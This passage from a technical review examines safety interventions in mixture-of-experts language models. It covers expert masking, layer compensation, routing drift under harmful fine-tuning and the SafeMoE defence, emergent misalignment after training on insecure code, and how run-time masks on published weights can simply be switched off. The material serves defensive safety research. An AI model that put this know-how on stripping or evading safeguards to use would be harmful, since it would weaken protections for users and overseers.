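A developer should finalize the list of experts and the strength of the intervention before seeing any test prompts. The 889 new requests in the SafeStart experiment met that standard, but they used the same jailbreak wording as the original ones. A fuller test would present the same new requests in several forms: plain, inside jailbreaks of a type not used to choose the experts, translated, and at the end of a long conversation. This would separate the effect of the form from that of the topic.

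Results should be reported separately for each condition, because an average could hide a complete failure in one language. Each condition also needs enough prompts. With 100 prompts, a harmful compliance rate of 20% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, which is larger than many of the gains in the masking studies. Masking an equal number of random experts in each condition would show whether the chosen experts still matter under that condition.

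Recording how often the listed experts run in each condition, with the mask off, would take little effort. If they process 20% of tokens in plain requests and 2% in translated ones, the list has probably missed the experts that matter for translated requests. If they run equally often in both and the safety gain still disappears, something else is the cause, perhaps attention or compensation by later layers.

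### Compensation for a missing part

Researchers first studied compensation in dense models. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport an athlete plays. They replaced one layer's output with its output on a different prompt, then measured how much each later layer contributed to the score of the word the model had originally favoured. When they replaced the output of an attention layer that had raised this score, a later attention layer often raised it more than before. Some late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score, also lowered it less.

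At middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. For example, if removing a layer directly lowers a word's logit by 2, later layers restore 1.4, leaving a net loss of 0.6. All else being equal, the odds of that word then fall by a factor of 1.8 instead of 7.4.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same kind of recovery in several model families after the removal of single attention heads, but the recovery was incomplete and varied greatly between prompts. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) disputes that the network responds to damage at all. It argues that the components that seem to step in already oppose the removed component in the intact model. On either account, removing a component changes the output less than the component's own contribution would suggest.

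The developer measures harmful compliance on the whole network, so the measured gain already reflects any compensation by later layers on the test prompts, and that compensation does not make the gain fade over time. But later layers may compensate more on other prompts. Compensation can also spoil the selection of experts, because removing one expert at a time will make an expert with a good backup look unimportant.

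The closest evidence in MoE models comes from a second experiment by Engmann and colleagues. They zeroed up to seven of the eight experts running on a token in one OLMoE layer at a time, starting with those the router weighted most. The table shows the average rise in the model's loss and the corresponding change in the probability of the correct next token.

| OLMoE layer | 1 expert removed | 2 removed | 7 removed | Probability after removing 7 |
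|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.028 | 97% of original |
| Tenth | 0.029 | 0.060 | 0.083 | 92% of original |
| Sixteenth (last) | 0.082 | 0.155 | 0.431 | 65% of original |

The pattern is consistent with later layers compensating for a loss, since the last layer has none after it to do so. A simpler explanation is that the early layers may have had little damage to repair, because zeroing one expert moved the token's vector about 41 times as far in the last layer as in the first. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

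The averages also hide rare failures. Even in the last layer, removing seven experts raised the loss by less than 0.02 on the median token, but by at least 2.6 on the worst 5% of tokens. An increase of that size cuts the probability of the correct token to 7% or less of its original value, and a refusal can depend on one such token at the start of an answer. OLMoE also tolerated losing experts in a single layer, but its refusals weakened when Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues halved the number of experts in every layer.

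### How fine-tuning shifts the routing of harmful requests

Companies often fine-tune a finished model on their own data, and a small amount of harmful material in that data can undo much of its safety training. Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, asked what happens to routing when it does. They compared the router's probabilities for the last token of each harmful request before fine-tuning, p⁰, with those afterwards, p:

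$$\text{drift} = \sum_i p^0_i \log \frac{p^0_i}{p_i}$$

The drift is zero if nothing has changed. If a layer gave its two experts 0.6 and 0.4 before and gives them 0.3 and 0.7 afterwards, the drift is about 0.19.

In OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, drift and harmful answers increased together as fine-tuning went on. Some drift also occurred when the models were fine-tuned on an ordinary instruction dataset with nothing harmful added, and they became somewhat less safe.

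In the main experiments, fine-tuning changed only the attention layers, with trainable updates amounting to about 0.01% to 0.02% of the parameters. The routers and experts kept their original weights, but routing drifted because the routers received different vectors. Experts listed before fine-tuning would therefore be unaltered, but harmful requests might no longer pass through them. A hard mask would still block those experts, while a graded shift like the one in *MASCing*, tuned to the old router scores, could be too weak or too strong. The results for SteerMoE and *MASCing* described earlier do not cover models fine-tuned after the experts were chosen.

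#### Keeping the routing stable

SafeMoE, the defence that Kim and colleagues propose, penalises drift in how the model routes harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, it records how the original model routes 100 such requests. At intervals during training, it adjusts the model to bring their routing back towards this record. A temperature setting can focus the penalty on the highest-ranked experts.

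The team tested eight models. They trained the first three on 5,000 dialogue summaries mixed with 500 harmful examples, and the other five on 500 harmful examples alone. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the model answered unsafely, as judged by Llama Guard 4.

| Model | Original | After ordinary fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with SafeMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 0 | 62 | 5 |
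| Qwen1.5-MoE | 3 | 49 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0 | 70 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2 | 84 | 7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 67 | 4 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 2 | 83 | 2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7 | 79 | 3 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 7 | 78 | 8 |

SafeMoE also beat four existing defences on the first three models. One of them, mixing safe examples into the training data, still left 46% of OLMoE's answers unsafe. SafeMoE made training about 2% longer and lowered accuracy on the summaries by at most one point. It did worst when OLMoE trained on database queries instead of summaries, leaving 17% of answers unsafe. When all of OLMoE's weights were fine-tuned, 58% of answers were unsafe without SafeMoE and 2% with it.

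These results are better evidence that routing matters than the correlation alone, because drift and harmful answers could both rise with training for unrelated reasons. They do not prove that routing is the whole cause, because reducing the drift also changes the vectors that reach the router, which carry the refusal direction. The tests used plain harmful requests, so it is unclear whether SafeMoE preserves resistance to jailbreaks.

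A model can also look safer because its routing has changed. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary safety training of a whole MoE model can lower attack success by routing tokens away from vulnerable experts without repairing them. That gain may disappear if a later prompt or further training sends tokens back to those experts. Their routing-aware training method, RASA, is designed to prevent training from bypassing vulnerable experts in this way.

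Safety placed in shared experts is less vulnerable to drift. Meng and colleagues report that adding SEAL to a router-level defence reduced harmful compliance to 4.8%, less than a fifth of the rate with the router-level defence alone. SEAL by itself gave only limited protection against harmful fine-tuning.

### When narrow training spreads

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour sometimes makes it behave badly on unrelated questions, an effect called "emergent misalignment". In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it then sometimes expressed a wish to harm people. If MoE models keep different behaviours in different experts, the bad behaviour might spread less in them than in dense models.

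*Emergent Misalignment in Mixture-of-Experts Models* offers some support for this. When GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral-8x7B were fine-tuned on insecure code and unsafe medical advice, the sparser models showed less emergent misalignment. Qwen3 runs 6% of its experts on each token, GPT-OSS 12.5% and Mixtral 25%. But the models come from different developers and differ in much more than sparsity, and a trend across three points could easily be chance.

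Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, give a reason to doubt that the safety gain lasts under further training. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and on secure code, then had both versions complete 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions from 0 to 10. Only two models, both MoE, were consistently worse after training on insecure code than on secure code. Qwen3-235B was worse by 1.0 and 1.2 points in two runs, and DeepSeek-V3.1 by 3.1 and 4.4 points.

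Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that a model's size matters more than its architecture for emergent misalignment, and larger models did show more of it (a correlation of 0.67). Their sample cannot fully settle this, because all the open models above 200 billion parameters were MoE models. It does show that having many experts does not prevent emergent misalignment. Stopping training early often prevented it. In five of the seven runs where misalignment emerged, the model had learned at least 90% of the coding task before the misalignment became significant.

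Orgad and colleagues pruned weights linked to one narrow kind of harm from dense models, then fine-tuned the models on that kind of harm or another. Pruning reduced emergent misalignment in every combination they tried, and the models mostly kept their general abilities. The safety gain from pruning can therefore last through some later training, but not through training aimed directly at harmful answers.

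*MoE-RBench* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) also offers evidence on whether the MoE design makes behaviour more stable. It compared small MoE models with dense models that use a similar number of parameters per token. The MoE models averaged 2.41% higher accuracy on adversarial inputs and 1.92% higher accuracy on text unlike their training data, and were about equally safe on harmful requests. The adversarial inputs were hard questions about whether one sentence follows from another, so the accuracy gain on them has little bearing on jailbreaks. The models are also far smaller than current ones, with at most 3.5 billion parameters active per token.

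### Masks and deletion in published models

A company that hosts its own model controls whether a mask is on. Its users can send text and perhaps pay for fine-tuning, but they cannot access the router. Once the company publishes the weights, a mask applied at run time is only a setting in the software of whoever runs the model, and they can turn it off. A checksum would not detect this, because it only shows whether the weights file has changed, and turning off the mask leaves the file unchanged.

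Deletion is harder to reverse because someone has to train the missing function back in. How hard that is depends on what the developer deleted. After Shilov and colleagues deleted a module trained to hold biology knowledge, the model was slow to relearn it, but the harmful behaviour that Orgad and colleagues pruned came back after very little training. Deleting an ordinary expert is probably closer to the second case, because other experts and the attention layers may retain much of what it did.

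Deleting experts also protects a model only if its complete version has never been public. Anyone can already download Qwen3-30B-A3B, Mixtral and OLMoE with all their experts, so a safer copy with some experts removed would help operators who want one but would not stop others from using the original.
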